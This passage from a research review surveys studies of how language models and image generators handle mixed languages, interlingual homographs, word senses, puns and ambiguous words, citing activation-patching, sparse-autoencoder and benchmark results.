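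Schut and colleagues also mixed two languages artificially by blending, in varying proportions, the activations for the same question in each language, such as what the capital of Canada is. Accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages. This is expected if an activation vector is roughly the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language, because blending weakens each language part but leaves the fact at full strength. The result suggests that a conflict between languages need not damage the content, which fits the prediction that models keep frequently combined features, such as language and topic, from interfering.

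In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) traced how the output language emerges across a model's layers. They chose passages that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and poorly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activation vector of the prompt's last token from the successful translation into the failing one, one layer at a time. To separate language from content, they also copied vectors from translations of unrelated passages.

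In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the vector at around layer 16 switched most outputs to English, even if the vector came from an unrelated passage. Content became available one layer later. On four-option multiple-choice reading questions, copying the vector from the same question in a stronger language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from other questions never did much better than chance. Other output languages became fixed later, at around layer 24. Even there, copying a vector switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and only 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had the same order of stages at different depths, although the stages were less distinct in Llama.

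In mixed text, then, a conflict between two languages might be strong in some layers and absent in others, so an experiment that measures only one layer could miss it. But the prompts in this study named the output language, and the passages weren't mixed, so researchers would need to repeat the test on code-switched sentences to check this.

The results also give reason for caution about SAEs. Copying whole vectors at certain layers put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English, but adding and removing SAE features at the same layers left the figure at its usual 0–5%. In later layers, SAE features captured the difference between Norwegian and Swedish well, but changing them at the last token didn't change the output language. Andrylie and colleagues did change the output language, but by altering many features at every token and in several layers. A feature can therefore identify a language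 accurately without controlling the output at that point.

### Where mixed sentences sit between their parent languages

Researchers can compare a mixed sentence's activations with those of its single-language translations instead of looking for individual features. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual questions in ten models. Each question had an English version, a version in one of nine other languages, and two mixed versions. For example, one mixed version, "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", has English grammar and the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the other has Korean grammar and the English title.

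The researchers averaged the activations over each question's tokens and calculated how much more similar the mixed question was to the English version than to the other-language version. In the upper half of the layers, this measure averaged +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar. The two kinds of question also differ in their share of English tokens, but in the two models the researchers checked, a clear gap remained when both languages supplied similar numbers of tokens. The researchers also changed the order of the words while keeping the words the same, and found that the language of the words determines which version the question is closer to, while the grammar affects how much closer.

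An average over tokens can't show whether any single token carries both languages, because it could fall between English and Korean even if every token belonged entirely to one or the other. The measure is also only relative, so a mixed question could be closer to English than to Korean and still be far from both.

In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found something like this in encoders, models that represent a text for tasks such as classification instead of continuing it. They collected 21,139 sentences in English, Hindi and a Hindi-English mixture, then tested whether a sentence's representation was closer to that of its translation than to those of ten other sentences. By chance, this would happen 9% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches in the last layer, averaged over both directions.

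| Encoder | English and Hindi | English and mixed | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54 | 49 | 33 |
| XLM-R | 57 | 51 | 39 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 21 | 69 | 20 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 84 | 90 | 75 |

In the two standard encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, English and Hindi matched each other better than either matched sentences mixing the two. On a two-dimensional map of mBERT's representations, the mixed sentences formed a separate cluster. The two Hing-RoBERTa models are XLM-R trained further on Hindi-English text. In the "Mixed" version, whose further training also included Hindi in its own script, the mixed sentences lay between the two languages and partly overlapped with them. The other version, whose further training included Hindi only in Latin letters, became much worse at matching English with ordinary Hindi.

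Script is a simpler explanation than interference for the distance between the mixed sentences and both parent languages. The mixed sentences were all in Latin letters and the Hindi ones in Devanagari, so a model with little training on romanized Hindi might treat it almost as a separate language. The separation also depends on the layer. Averaged over all layers, XLM-R matched the three pairs about equally well, at 67–68%. The success of the Mixed version shows that an encoder with suitable training can represent mixed text as related to both languages.

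### Do language directions point away from each other?

None of these language-model studies reports how much the directions for different languages overlap, so they don't test the pattern that Elhage and colleagues found in toy models. Schut and colleagues found that directions for the same topic in different languages are fairly similar, but those directions represent topics rather than languages. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) compares each language's direction with a direction for text quality. In Llama models the two are often nearly opposite, but this doesn't show how the directions for two languages, such as French and Korean, relate to each other.

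In the SASFT study by Deng and colleagues, a Chinese feature can have a negative average pre-activation on Thai text. This is not evidence of opposite directions either, because the SAE adds a constant to each pre-activation, and a negative constant would be enough to make the average negative.

The removal experiment by Deng and colleagues is better evidence. Their formula deletes everything along the French direction, whether positive or negative. If the Japanese direction were exactly opposite, removing French would also remove Japanese, yet predictions in Japanese hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that French and Japanese are an antipodal pair in Gemma 2 2B. A weaker overlap is still possible. If two directions overlap by −c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length, which is 87% for an overlap of −0.5. The model may also have other Japanese features that make up for a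 partial loss, as seems to happen with French.

The overlap between language features should be easy to measure directly, because the SAEs for several of these models are public. A researcher could take the top feature for each language in a given layer, scale the feature directions to length 1 and calculate the dot product of each pair. Pairs of unrelated features from the same layer would provide a baseline.

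However, the measured overlap depends on how a language's direction is defined. A common method subtracts the average activation over all languages from the average for that language. These directions always add up to zero, so with ten languages and directions of equal length, the average overlap must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if training did nothing to push the languages apart. Only overlaps well below that value would support the prediction.

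## How do models handle a word that means different things in different languages or contexts?

A reader usually needs only one meaning of a word like *room* or *bank*. Language models use the surrounding words to find it, and their representations of the different meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers. Yet several models released by 2024 did badly on words that two languages share. Their errors often look like a preference for one answer or for English, and the experiments don't show that the two meanings interfered with each other inside the model.

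### How bilinguals choose a reading

Bilingual people seem to retrieve both meanings of an interlingual homograph even when only one language is in use. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) describes an experiment in which German speakers read English sentences, some ending in a homograph. After each sentence, they decided whether a string of letters was a real word. They were slower when the word was related to the homograph's German meaning. Watching a film in German beforehand made the German meaning more disruptive.

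The effect of a shared spelling is easier to see in translation. In data that van Geffen analyses, Dutch-English bilinguals took an average of 1,185 milliseconds to translate Dutch homographs such as *rage* (a trend) into English, compared with 987 for ordinary Dutch words. From English into Dutch, the averages were 1,136 and 997. The delay was much smaller when the translation also resembled the homograph, as with the Dutch *boot* (boat), and it can disappear in tasks that involve only one language.

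*Multilink* (Dijkstra, Wahl and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name that matched human data better than two earlier models. The model failed on homographs because it answers with the first pronunciation to pass a threshold. For the Dutch word *room*, which means "cream", the English pronunciation of *room* passed the threshold before that of *cream*.

van Geffen tried to fix this with lateral inhibition, in which active words suppress each other. A small amount brought the simulated recognition times closer to human ones, but it didn't solve the translation problem, and a large amount could suppress the correct translation along with its rivals. What worked was an explicit check that a candidate belonged to the target language and had the same meaning as the input. With this check, the model's translation times had a correlation of 0.54 with human times across 254 items.

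Each word in Multilink has its own nodes, and a programmer added any suppression between them, so this competition is not interference in the sense of superposition. But the model illustrates that two active readings need not cause an error, as long as the system has the information to choose between them and a way to use it.

### Tests of words that two languages share

Tanwar and colleagues tested five open models on word pairs, each with one English word and one Spanish, French or German word. Some pairs were cognates, some were translations with different spellings, and some were homographs with different meanings, including near matches in spelling such as the English *blank* and the Spanish *blanco* (a target). After seeing eight labelled examples, the models had to answer "True" if the words in a new pair had the same meaning and "False" if not. The table gives the percentage of correct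 answers for four of the models.

| Model | Cognates | Translations with different spellings | Homographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 65 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 72 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 72 | 29 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 22 | 10 | 90 |

BLOOMZ favours the answer "False", which is right for every homograph pair and wrong for every other pair. It gave that answer for 90% of homographs, 90% of translations and 78% of cognates, so its high score on homographs reflects this bias and not an ability to distinguish them from translations.

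The same check makes the other models' results look less like a special problem with homographs. Llama 3 answered "True" for 75% of homographs and 72% of translations. The figures were 71% and 72% for Llama 3.1, and 63% and 65% for Mistral. These models tended to answer "True", which lowers the homograph score even if a model has learned neither word's meaning. The fifth model, Llama 2, got 55% of the homographs right, close to guessing.

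Spelling did affect the answers. When the two words were identical, as with the English *gift* and the German *Gift* (poison), the two Llama 3 models and Mistral got only 0–9% right, compared with 24–58% for near matches. Identical pairs make an odd question, since the prompt gives the same word twice without a sentence around either. The labelled examples could include such a pair marked "False", but the reason for that label would be easy to miss.

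In a second test, the models chose between two definitions of a word in a named language. For homographs, the wrong option was the word's meaning in the other language. For the Spanish *embarazada*, for example, the options were "pregnant" and "embarrassed". If the other language's meaning competed strongly, homographs should be much harder than other words. For French words, Llama 3.1 got 77% of cognates, 76% of translations and 70% of homographs right. For Spanish words, it got 74%, 74% and 72%. This suggests that competition was weak, though the models weren't very good at the task. Llama 3.1 had the highest overall score, at 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

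The third test put the homographs into sentences. In one, a "balón" floats into the sky after it slips from a woman's grasp at a fair. *Balón* is Spanish for a ball, but in this English context it suggests a balloon. Trained linguists read Llama 3.1's explanations of such words and recorded which meaning it had used. For French, German and Spanish words in English sentences, it used the English meaning in 60–69% of cases, as the context suggested. It also used the English meaning in 62% of cases when English words appeared in sentences in the other languages, even though the context suggested the other language's meaning.

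Llama 3.1 therefore relied on context much more when the context was English. Training mostly on English would produce this asymmetry, but it isn't obvious that interference between two overlapping meanings would. The sentences are also deliberately odd, and a person might reasonably treat "balón" as a misspelling.

An earlier benchmark, StingrayBench, used more natural sentences. In *Thank You, Stingray*, Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write its 705 test items for English-German, Chinese-Japanese, Indonesian-Malay and Indonesian-Tagalog. The name comes from *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. An Indonesian sentence about being happy this morning becomes nonsense about a stingray if its Tagalog translation keeps *pagi*. In one task, models chose which of two sentences made more sense, or answered that both did. In the other,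 they judged whether a sentence used the word correctly.

The models ranged from 0.3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Several, including GPT-4o mini, scored at least 90% for cognates on a measure that combines accuracy in both languages. Most models were close to chance on false friends. Here too, a preference for one answer could explain much of the pattern, because in the yes-or-no task a model that accepts every sentence gets all the cognates right and about half of the false friends.

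Most models did better on English-German false friends than on those in other language pairs, which fits with the amount of English in their training data. Larger models tended to do better, except on Indonesian-Malay. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect these two languages are so similar that models have trouble telling them apart. The scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

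### Training with and without shared tokens

None of these tests shows whether sharing a token between two meanings causes the errors, because the researchers used existing models. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small Dutch-English models for *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* so that they could choose which words shared a token. They listed 2,806 "friends", which have the same spelling and meaning in both languages, such as *winter*, and 511 false friends, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch.

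A shared word had one token, and training on both languages shaped its embedding, the list of numbers with which a model starts processing a token. A separated word had a Dutch token and an English token, and the language of the sentence determined which one the model received. One model shared both groups, one shared only the friends, one only the false friends, and one neither. Each model's training set had about 400 million tokens, three-quarters of them Dutch.

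The researchers then measured how well each model predicted a word in a sentence, using its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives a word, given the words before it. Less likely words have higher surprisal, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Each test compared two words after the same opening. In one English sentence used to test friends, residents dislike either "the winter" or "the prison". A Dutch sentence used to test false friends mentions images of either "de brand" (the fire) or "de kogel" (the bullet).

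Friends and false friends both had lower surprisal than their control words when the languages shared a token for them. With separate tokens, neither group differed significantly from its controls. False friends were not harder to predict than ordinary words in any model. This agrees with Kallini and colleagues' finding that sharing tokens helps even when the tokens' meanings differ between languages.

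The likely reason is that a model that shares *brand* between the languages is trained on the token more often, because it appears in both Dutch and English text. When Škrjanec and colleagues accounted for how often each word occurred in each language, the advantage of false friends fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. But the control words hardly ever occur in the other language, so it is difficult to separate the effect of being a false friend from that of the extra training.

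Sharing also made the model's vectors for a word in Dutch and in English sentences more similar, whether or not the meanings matched. This could blur the two meanings of *brand*, but surprisal at the word itself wouldn't reveal it. Surprisal depends on the probability the model gave the spelling, which can be high even if the model confuses the meanings. A better test would examine the model's predictions for the next few words. After "de brand", for example, a model that had confused the two meanings might give too much probability to words about companies.

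The evidence is also thinner than it looks from the word lists, because the surprisal tests used only 22 sentences for friends and 32 for false friends. The comparison with people is weak too. People found friends easier to read than control words, and false friends no different. Only the model that shared just the friends matched these results, and it did so because the researchers had labelled the words in advance, which no one does for human readers.

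### How context selects a meaning

A word can also have several meanings within one language, and researchers have studied how models choose between them internally. The information needed to choose has to come from other words, and attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that connect an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly" before "lamb". They used the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at many points in training.

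In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 gave an average of 76% of its attention to the deciding word. This head and a neighbouring one began to attend more to that word at about the same time in training as the model learned to separate meanings. Disabling the heads the researchers had identified made the model worse at separating meanings, which is evidence that it uses them.

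Many heads in the small model also worked less well when Rivière and Trott moved the deciding word away from the ambiguous one or changed its part of speech. Some heads in a model with 410 million parameters were much less affected by these changes. They also compared the distance between a word's vectors in two sentences with people's ratings of how related its meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model, 52% for the 410-million-parameter model and 60% for the best one. Agreement between people was 64% on the same scale. A model that confuses two meanings may therefore just be too small to use the context well.

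In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tracked how three models of different sizes represent ambiguous words at every layer. They collected pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At each layer, they calculated the cosine distance between the word's two activation vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The table shows typical distances for words with unrelated meanings.

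| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the vectors moved apart until the middle layers and then partly came back together. Words with related meanings, such as *mouse* (the animal and the computer device), followed the same pattern. The researchers also used the logit lens to read the next-word predictions from each layer. Unlike the vectors, these predictions kept diverging and differed most in the late layers.

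Vectors can become more similar while their predictions become less so, because cosine distance depends on the whole vector and a prediction may depend on only a small part of it. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, but a later component that uses just the second number gets 1 from one and −1 from the other, so it can distinguish them perfectly. Similar late-layer vectors therefore don't show that two meanings have merged or that they interfere.

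To check whether the late vectors still carried the distinction, Scott and colleagues used activation patching, the copying technique that Qian and Scherrer applied to output languages. They copied the ambiguous word's vector from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and measured what share of the model's top ten predictions then matched those for the first sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, the share was 23–34% after copying in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late ones.

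The late-layer result is partly guaranteed, because a model computes its next-word prediction from the vector at the current position. Copying that whole vector at the very end must copy the prediction too, whatever the vector represents. The middle-layer result is more informative because many layers of processing remain. It suggests that the vector already contains most of what determines the prediction.

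That may include more than the word's meaning, however. "Bear" is a noun in one of the sentences above and a verb in the other, and the sentences have different topics. Both differences affect the next word. The researchers had also kept only pairs for which the model's predictions differed. As a control, they measured words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The typical distance in Llama's middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for ambiguous words, which rules out word order as the main cause. But a fairer comparison would use a word with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences, such as "bear" in a sentence about a grizzly bear catching salmon and another about a polar bear in a zoo.

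### Does each meaning have its own feature?

If a model represents the two meanings of a word as separate features, an SAE might find them. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small with 1,112 pairs of sentences. Half of the pairs used a word in the same sense and half in different senses. The researchers checked whether the SAE's most active feature on the word was the same in both sentences. Ideally, the feature would differ exactly when the meaning did.

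This worked well for some words. In a sentence about astronauts walking in "space", the most active feature promoted words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the "space" between someone's teeth, a different feature was most active and promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", though "shuttle" was also among its top words. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top feature promoted the endings "oons" and "istics", as in *balloons* and *ballistics*. It seems to represent how the spelling might continue rather than anything about dancing. So an SAE sometimes gives each meaning its own feature, but a different top feature does not prove that it has.

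These scores need the same caution as BLOOMZ's. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs whose top features differ. An SAE that activates features at random gets nearly perfect specificity, because its top features almost always differ, even when the meaning is the same. In GPT-2 Small, specificity rose from around the sixth of 12 layers. It was also higher for an SAE trained on the output of attention than for SAEs trained on other parts of the same layer, which fits the idea that attention brings in the context that determines a word's meaning. However, the attention SAE did worse on a score that also includes same-meaning pairs, so some of its advantage probably comes from splitting a single meaning across several features.

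The results also depended on the design of the SAE. Larger dictionaries separated meanings better, up to a size of about 64 features per model dimension. Two newer types of SAE, which reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features, did worse on this test than the standard type. So if two meanings have the same top feature, the cause may be the SAE rather than the model.

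Given these results, a model picking the wrong meaning isn't enough to show interference. Interference requires both meanings to have active features on the same token, so it can't be the cause if context has suppressed one meaning's feature. If the model has a single feature for both meanings, the problem is a failure to separate them rather than interference. Minegishi and colleagues looked only at the most active feature, so their results don't show whether a weaker feature for the other meaning was also active.

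A more direct test would first find a feature for each meaning of *room* in a Dutch-English model, using sentences where the meaning is clear. The researcher could then look for sentences where the model gets the meaning wrong, check whether both features are active, and remove the unwanted one. If the readout of the right meaning then rises by the amount the overlap predicts, and the model's answer improves, interference is a good explanation. Most sentences favour one meaning too strongly to make this easy, but a pun makes both meanings relevant.

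## Can models keep both meanings of a pun, and what do image generators draw?

The best language models can usually name both meanings of a pun, although puns that depend on sound are harder for them. Their more common mistake is to label something a pun when it isn't. Image generators sometimes draw two meanings of an ambiguous word in the same picture, even if the user wanted only one. Similar things can also blend into a hybrid, which may involve interference, but there is little sign in these results of two meanings cancelling each other out.

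### Recognising, explaining and writing puns

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested eight language models on telling puns from other sentences, explaining puns and writing new ones. Most of the models recognised nearly all the puns, but they also mistook many proverbs and non-punning jokes for puns. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best, recognised 99% of homographic puns, in which both meanings share a spelling, but mistook 37% of the other sentences for puns. With a definition and six examples in the prompt, it mistook 24%.

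In a heterographic pun, a word in the sentence suggests a similar-sounding word that isn't there. When explaining these puns, GPT-3.5 Turbo named the visible word 91% of the time but the hidden word only 55% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's figures were 96% and 90%, and people's explanations included each word 97% of the time. Yet the models recognised heterographic puns about as well as homographic ones, so a model can apparently tell that a sentence is a pun without working out the hidden word.

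The likely cause is that a text model has to infer how words sound, as the survey *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025) suggests. In a test reported in *PunGraph* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, had to supply a pun's hidden word, and most of its wrong answers didn't sound enough like the visible word. Poor knowledge of pronunciation would produce this kind of error, but it isn't obvious why interference between two meanings would.

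Models also struggle with spoken puns. In *Words at Play*, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept audio, using 4,434 clips, mostly of written sentences read by synthetic voices. The models found the hidden word much more often when it sounded identical to the spoken word than when it only sounded similar. Unlike the text models, most of them also missed many puns.

Writing puns was the hardest task. When GPT-4 Turbo was given two words and their meanings, human judges accepted 60% of its homographic puns and 51% of its heterographic ones, compared with 86% and 84% of puns written by people. Models often failed by using the key word twice, once for each meaning. A person wrote "When longshoremen show up late for work they get docked", in which *docked* refers to both pay and ships. A model wrote "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time". Xu and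 colleagues call this lazy pun generation, and found that it persisted even when they instructed models to use the word only once.

Interference could explain why models tend to use the pun word twice, once for each meaning, since no single token then has to represent both. But Xu and colleagues point out that such sentences are also easier to construct. A real pun needs one context that suits both meanings. When the researchers supplied words from the context of a human pun, Llama 2 7B's success rate on homographic puns rose from 6% to 34%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60% to 67%. Finding a suitable context therefore seems to be much of the difficulty, although some of the improvement came from models reproducing the human pun.

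Puns are also hard to translate because two meanings that share a word in English seldom share one in French. *Pun Intended* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to write a new French pun instead of translating the English sentence. The prompts encourage words whose two meanings both fit the context. A second model checks whether the result is a pun, and if it isn't, the first model tries again, up to ten times.

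### Sentences with the pun removed

High scores for recognising puns can be misleading if a model has learned what puns usually look like. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) examined this with seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The standard dataset contains many stock phrasings, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", and 171 of the 173 test sentences with one of six such phrasings were puns.

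They therefore assembled 100 puns and 100 other sentences for each phrasing. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" removes the pun. On the new sentences, the models' precision (the share of sentences they labelled as puns that were puns) fell by 15–21 percentage points. GPT-4o's precision fell from 98% to 80%.

In a second test, Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 puns and replaced the key word. One of the originals was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where *dragon* suggests "drag on". The replacements were of four kinds:

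- a word related to the visible word (*wyvern*)
- a synonym of the hidden phrase (*prolong*)
- similar-sounding nonsense (*brag gone*)
- a random word (*tick*)

GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences with similar-sounding nonsense and 59% of those with a synonym of the hidden phrase. Its scores on the other two kinds fell between these figures. All seven models rejected about 80% or more of ordinary sentences without puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models repair the pun as they reason about it. That is fairly reasonable for "brag gone", which still sounds like "drag on" and which a person might call a bad pun, but not for "tick".

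Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. The table shows how many of the 80 contained each kind of error. Some answers contained more than one.

| Error in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context doesn't support a claimed meaning | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words don't sound or look enough alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
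| A word doesn't have the claimed meaning | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One model, for instance, explained *crustacean* as a species of bird, but most errors involved real meanings that didn't fit the sentence or pairs of words that didn't sound alike.

These models mostly added meanings that weren't there, whereas interference between two opposed features would weaken or erase meanings that were. Interference can also make an absent feature appear active, as in the pentagon of the toy models, so false puns don't rule it out. But the false alarms were more common in sentences that looked like puns, which a learned association with stock phrasings explains more simply. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that false alarms also arise because tokenisation hides the letters and sounds within words, and because models tend to agree with what a question seems to assume.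 Requiring the models to name the two words and their meanings raised precision on the stock phrasings by about 10%.

### Visual puns and newer models

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Did There*, tested more recent models on puns that combine a picture and a caption. In one example, two pears hold hands like a couple above the words "We make a great pear". An altered version with apples has the same scene and sentence structure but no pun. The benchmark, MultiPun, contains 445 puns and 890 altered versions.

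The researchers asked for a simple judgement in one task and a judgement with an explanation in another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for puns on words that sound identical, such as *pear* and *pair*, and for altered versions of those puns.

| Model | Puns, judgement only | Puns, with explanation | Altered, judgement only | Altered, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 79 | 38 | 91 |
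| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 97 | 27 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 97 | 13 | 35 |

GPT-5.1 could evidently reject most of the altered versions, but often didn't when it only had to answer yes or no. When the researchers asked whether an example was *not* a pun, its score on the altered versions rose from 38% to 58%, even though it still gave no explanation. A bias towards answering "pun" accounts for both results. Explaining might also reduce interference by giving each meaning its own tokens, but rewording the question doesn't do that.

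Models, especially small ones, were still weak at finding the hidden word. When explaining the sound-based puns it had recognised, Qwen3-VL 8B named the visible word 90% of the time and the hidden word 41% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 100% and 89%. Reasoning before answering also helped. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL named 59% of the hidden words, and its reasoning version named 81%. GPT-5.1 and the other two models in the table date from late 2025, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

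The image generator GPT-image-1 drew the pictures for MultiPun from detailed scene descriptions that GPT-4o had written. For the caption "I'm a big fan of yours", it drew an industrial fan cheering with a glow stick. When a picture didn't match, the researchers adjusted the description and tried again. Image generators can therefore combine two meanings in one picture, at least when the prompt describes both.

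### One word, two objects

Image generators also draw both meanings of a word when the prompt doesn't ask for both. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", and 11 of 12 images showed both the animal and a baseball bat. The paper calls this homonym duplication, and it happened in 80% of the images across 17 prompts with ambiguous words or phrases.

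The researchers designed these prompts to suit both meanings. For *fan*, DALL-E 2 usually drew the cooling device, but "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a device and a supporter in all 12 images. Most of the words, except *bass* and *date*, produced only one meaning when used alone. Specifying "a fruit bat" removed the baseball bat.

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measured how often duplication happens without such prompts. The researchers gave 11 newer models 171 ambiguous words, one at a time, and generated 50 images per word with each model. Human raters saw more than one meaning in about 5% of the images. The rate was 4% for *bass* and 7% for *date*, but 60% for *heel* and 57% for *diamond*. Some of the highest rates may reflect meanings that belong together, since a picture of someone wearing high heels shows both the heel of a foot and the heel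 of a shoe. The raters couldn't agree on about a tenth of the images.

Translation can create the same problem. The Russian word *свидание* means a romantic date, but a system that first translates it into English receives *date*, which can also mean a fruit or a day on the calendar. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 meanings that were unambiguous in Russian but shared 17 English words. After translation, half of the images showed a meaning the user hadn't intended, and 16.5% showed more than one. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, these figures fell to 22% and 8.9%. The errors arise because translation removes information, so they would occur even if the image generator represented every English meaning perfectly.

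An image generator can link two meanings of a word even when the prompt doesn't contain that word. Rassin and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", and it drew both the bird called a crane and the machine. This didn't happen when they asked simply for a bird and a construction site. The description seems to have led the model to an internal representation of "crane" that was linked to both meanings.

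### Adding two encodings together

White and Cotterell (2022) argue in *Schrödinger's Bat* that homonym duplication occurs because the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, represents a word like *bat* as a sum of its two meanings, and the image generator then draws both. They use "superposition" to mean only that one vector contains several meanings.

To test whether an image generator can draw a sum, they used Stable Diffusion, whose internal workings are public. Like DALL-E 2, it uses a text encoder called CLIP, which learned to give captions vectors similar to those of the matching images. White and Cotterell encoded two prompts separately, averaged the results and gave the average to the image generator:

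½ CLIP("cat") + ½ CLIP("tree")

Of 30 images generated from this average, 22 contained both a cat and a tree. Across all the reported pairs, 41.5% of images contained both objects, 55% contained one and 3% contained neither. However, the researchers reported only pairs that they had already seen produce both objects, so 41.5% is not an estimate for pairs in general. Results varied widely even among these pairs, with a bear and a hat appearing together in only 5 of 30 images.

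Other pairs blended. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and averaging "a completely black cat" with "a completely white cat" produced a single black-and-white cat. Averaging a red wall with a blue wall usually produced a wall in one colour and something else, such as a door, in the other.

The pattern resembles the groups of mutually exclusive features that Huang and Hahn describe. A picture can contain both a cat and a tree, but one animal can't be both a cat and a dog, and one coat can't be both all black and all white. Features from different groups would then coexist in the average, while those from the same group would interfere with each other.

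But the hybrids aren't a clear case of interference either. If the two animals' features were exactly opposite and equally strong, they would cancel and leave nothing of either animal, but the hybrid keeps something of both. "Cat" and "dog" may have similar encodings whose average represents an animal halfway between them. White and Cotterell suggest that similar concepts share representation space, and that the directions may be nearly perpendicular for pairs that produced both objects. They didn't measure these overlaps, so the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations.

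They also tried to control which meaning the generator drew. Using sentences such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", they found a direction for each meaning of *bat*. They took the vector for *bat* in an ambiguous prompt, removed its components along both directions and added the direction for the meaning they wanted. The generator drew that meaning more often, and the method also worked for words such as *crane* and *seal*.

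This shows that the directions affect the picture. It is weaker evidence that the original vector was a sum of both meanings, because adding a strong "baseball bat" component should produce more baseball bats whatever the vector contained before. White and Cotterell also report that ambiguous uses of a word tended to have negative values along both directions. If the vector were simply a sum of the two meanings, both values should be positive.

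Both 2022 papers noted that duplication was less common in smaller models. Citing the toy models of superposition, White and Cotterell suggested that a small model may lack the capacity to represent an unlikely meaning, while a large one can keep it without interference. The later results don't support this, since Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between a model's size and its rate of duplication.

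### Why a text model has to choose

White and Cotterell also explain why translation systems don't produce two meanings the way image generators do. To translate "a bat" into French, a model has to write either *chauve-souris* (the animal) or *batte* (the club). Even if its internal vector contains both meanings, the model converts that vector into a probability for each possible next word, and the system picks one word. Later words depend on that choice, so the model may choose the wrong meaning but is unlikely to switch to the other one halfway through.

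Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The encoding of the whole prompt guides every step, and no step requires a choice between meanings. If the prompt includes the word "bat", the animal can take shape in one part of the picture and the club in another.

The contrast is less sharp for puns, because a text model chooses a word rather than a meaning. If it writes *docked* in a sentence about longshoremen, the word leaves both meanings open. The model can also express two meanings one after the other, as in lazy puns, which are perhaps the closest equivalent in text to a picture with two bats. A translation with only one meaning therefore doesn't show that the other was absent from the model's activations or that interference suppressed it.

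### Macaronic words

The pieces of a macaronic word can all come from words with the same meaning. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, gave DALL-E 2 the word *uccoisegeljaros*, which combines parts of the Italian *uccelli*, the French *oiseaux*, the German *Vögel* and the Spanish *pájaros*, all meaning "birds". DALL-E 2 drew birds, although the word looks like nonsense to most people.

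Image generators learn from captions collected online, many of which aren't in English, so they can learn to associate parts of foreign words with what the pictures show. DALL-E 2 evidently combined such associations in a word that was almost certainly absent from its training data. The word parts don't have to match the tokenizer's divisions exactly, since some words that Millière divided at other points also produced birds.

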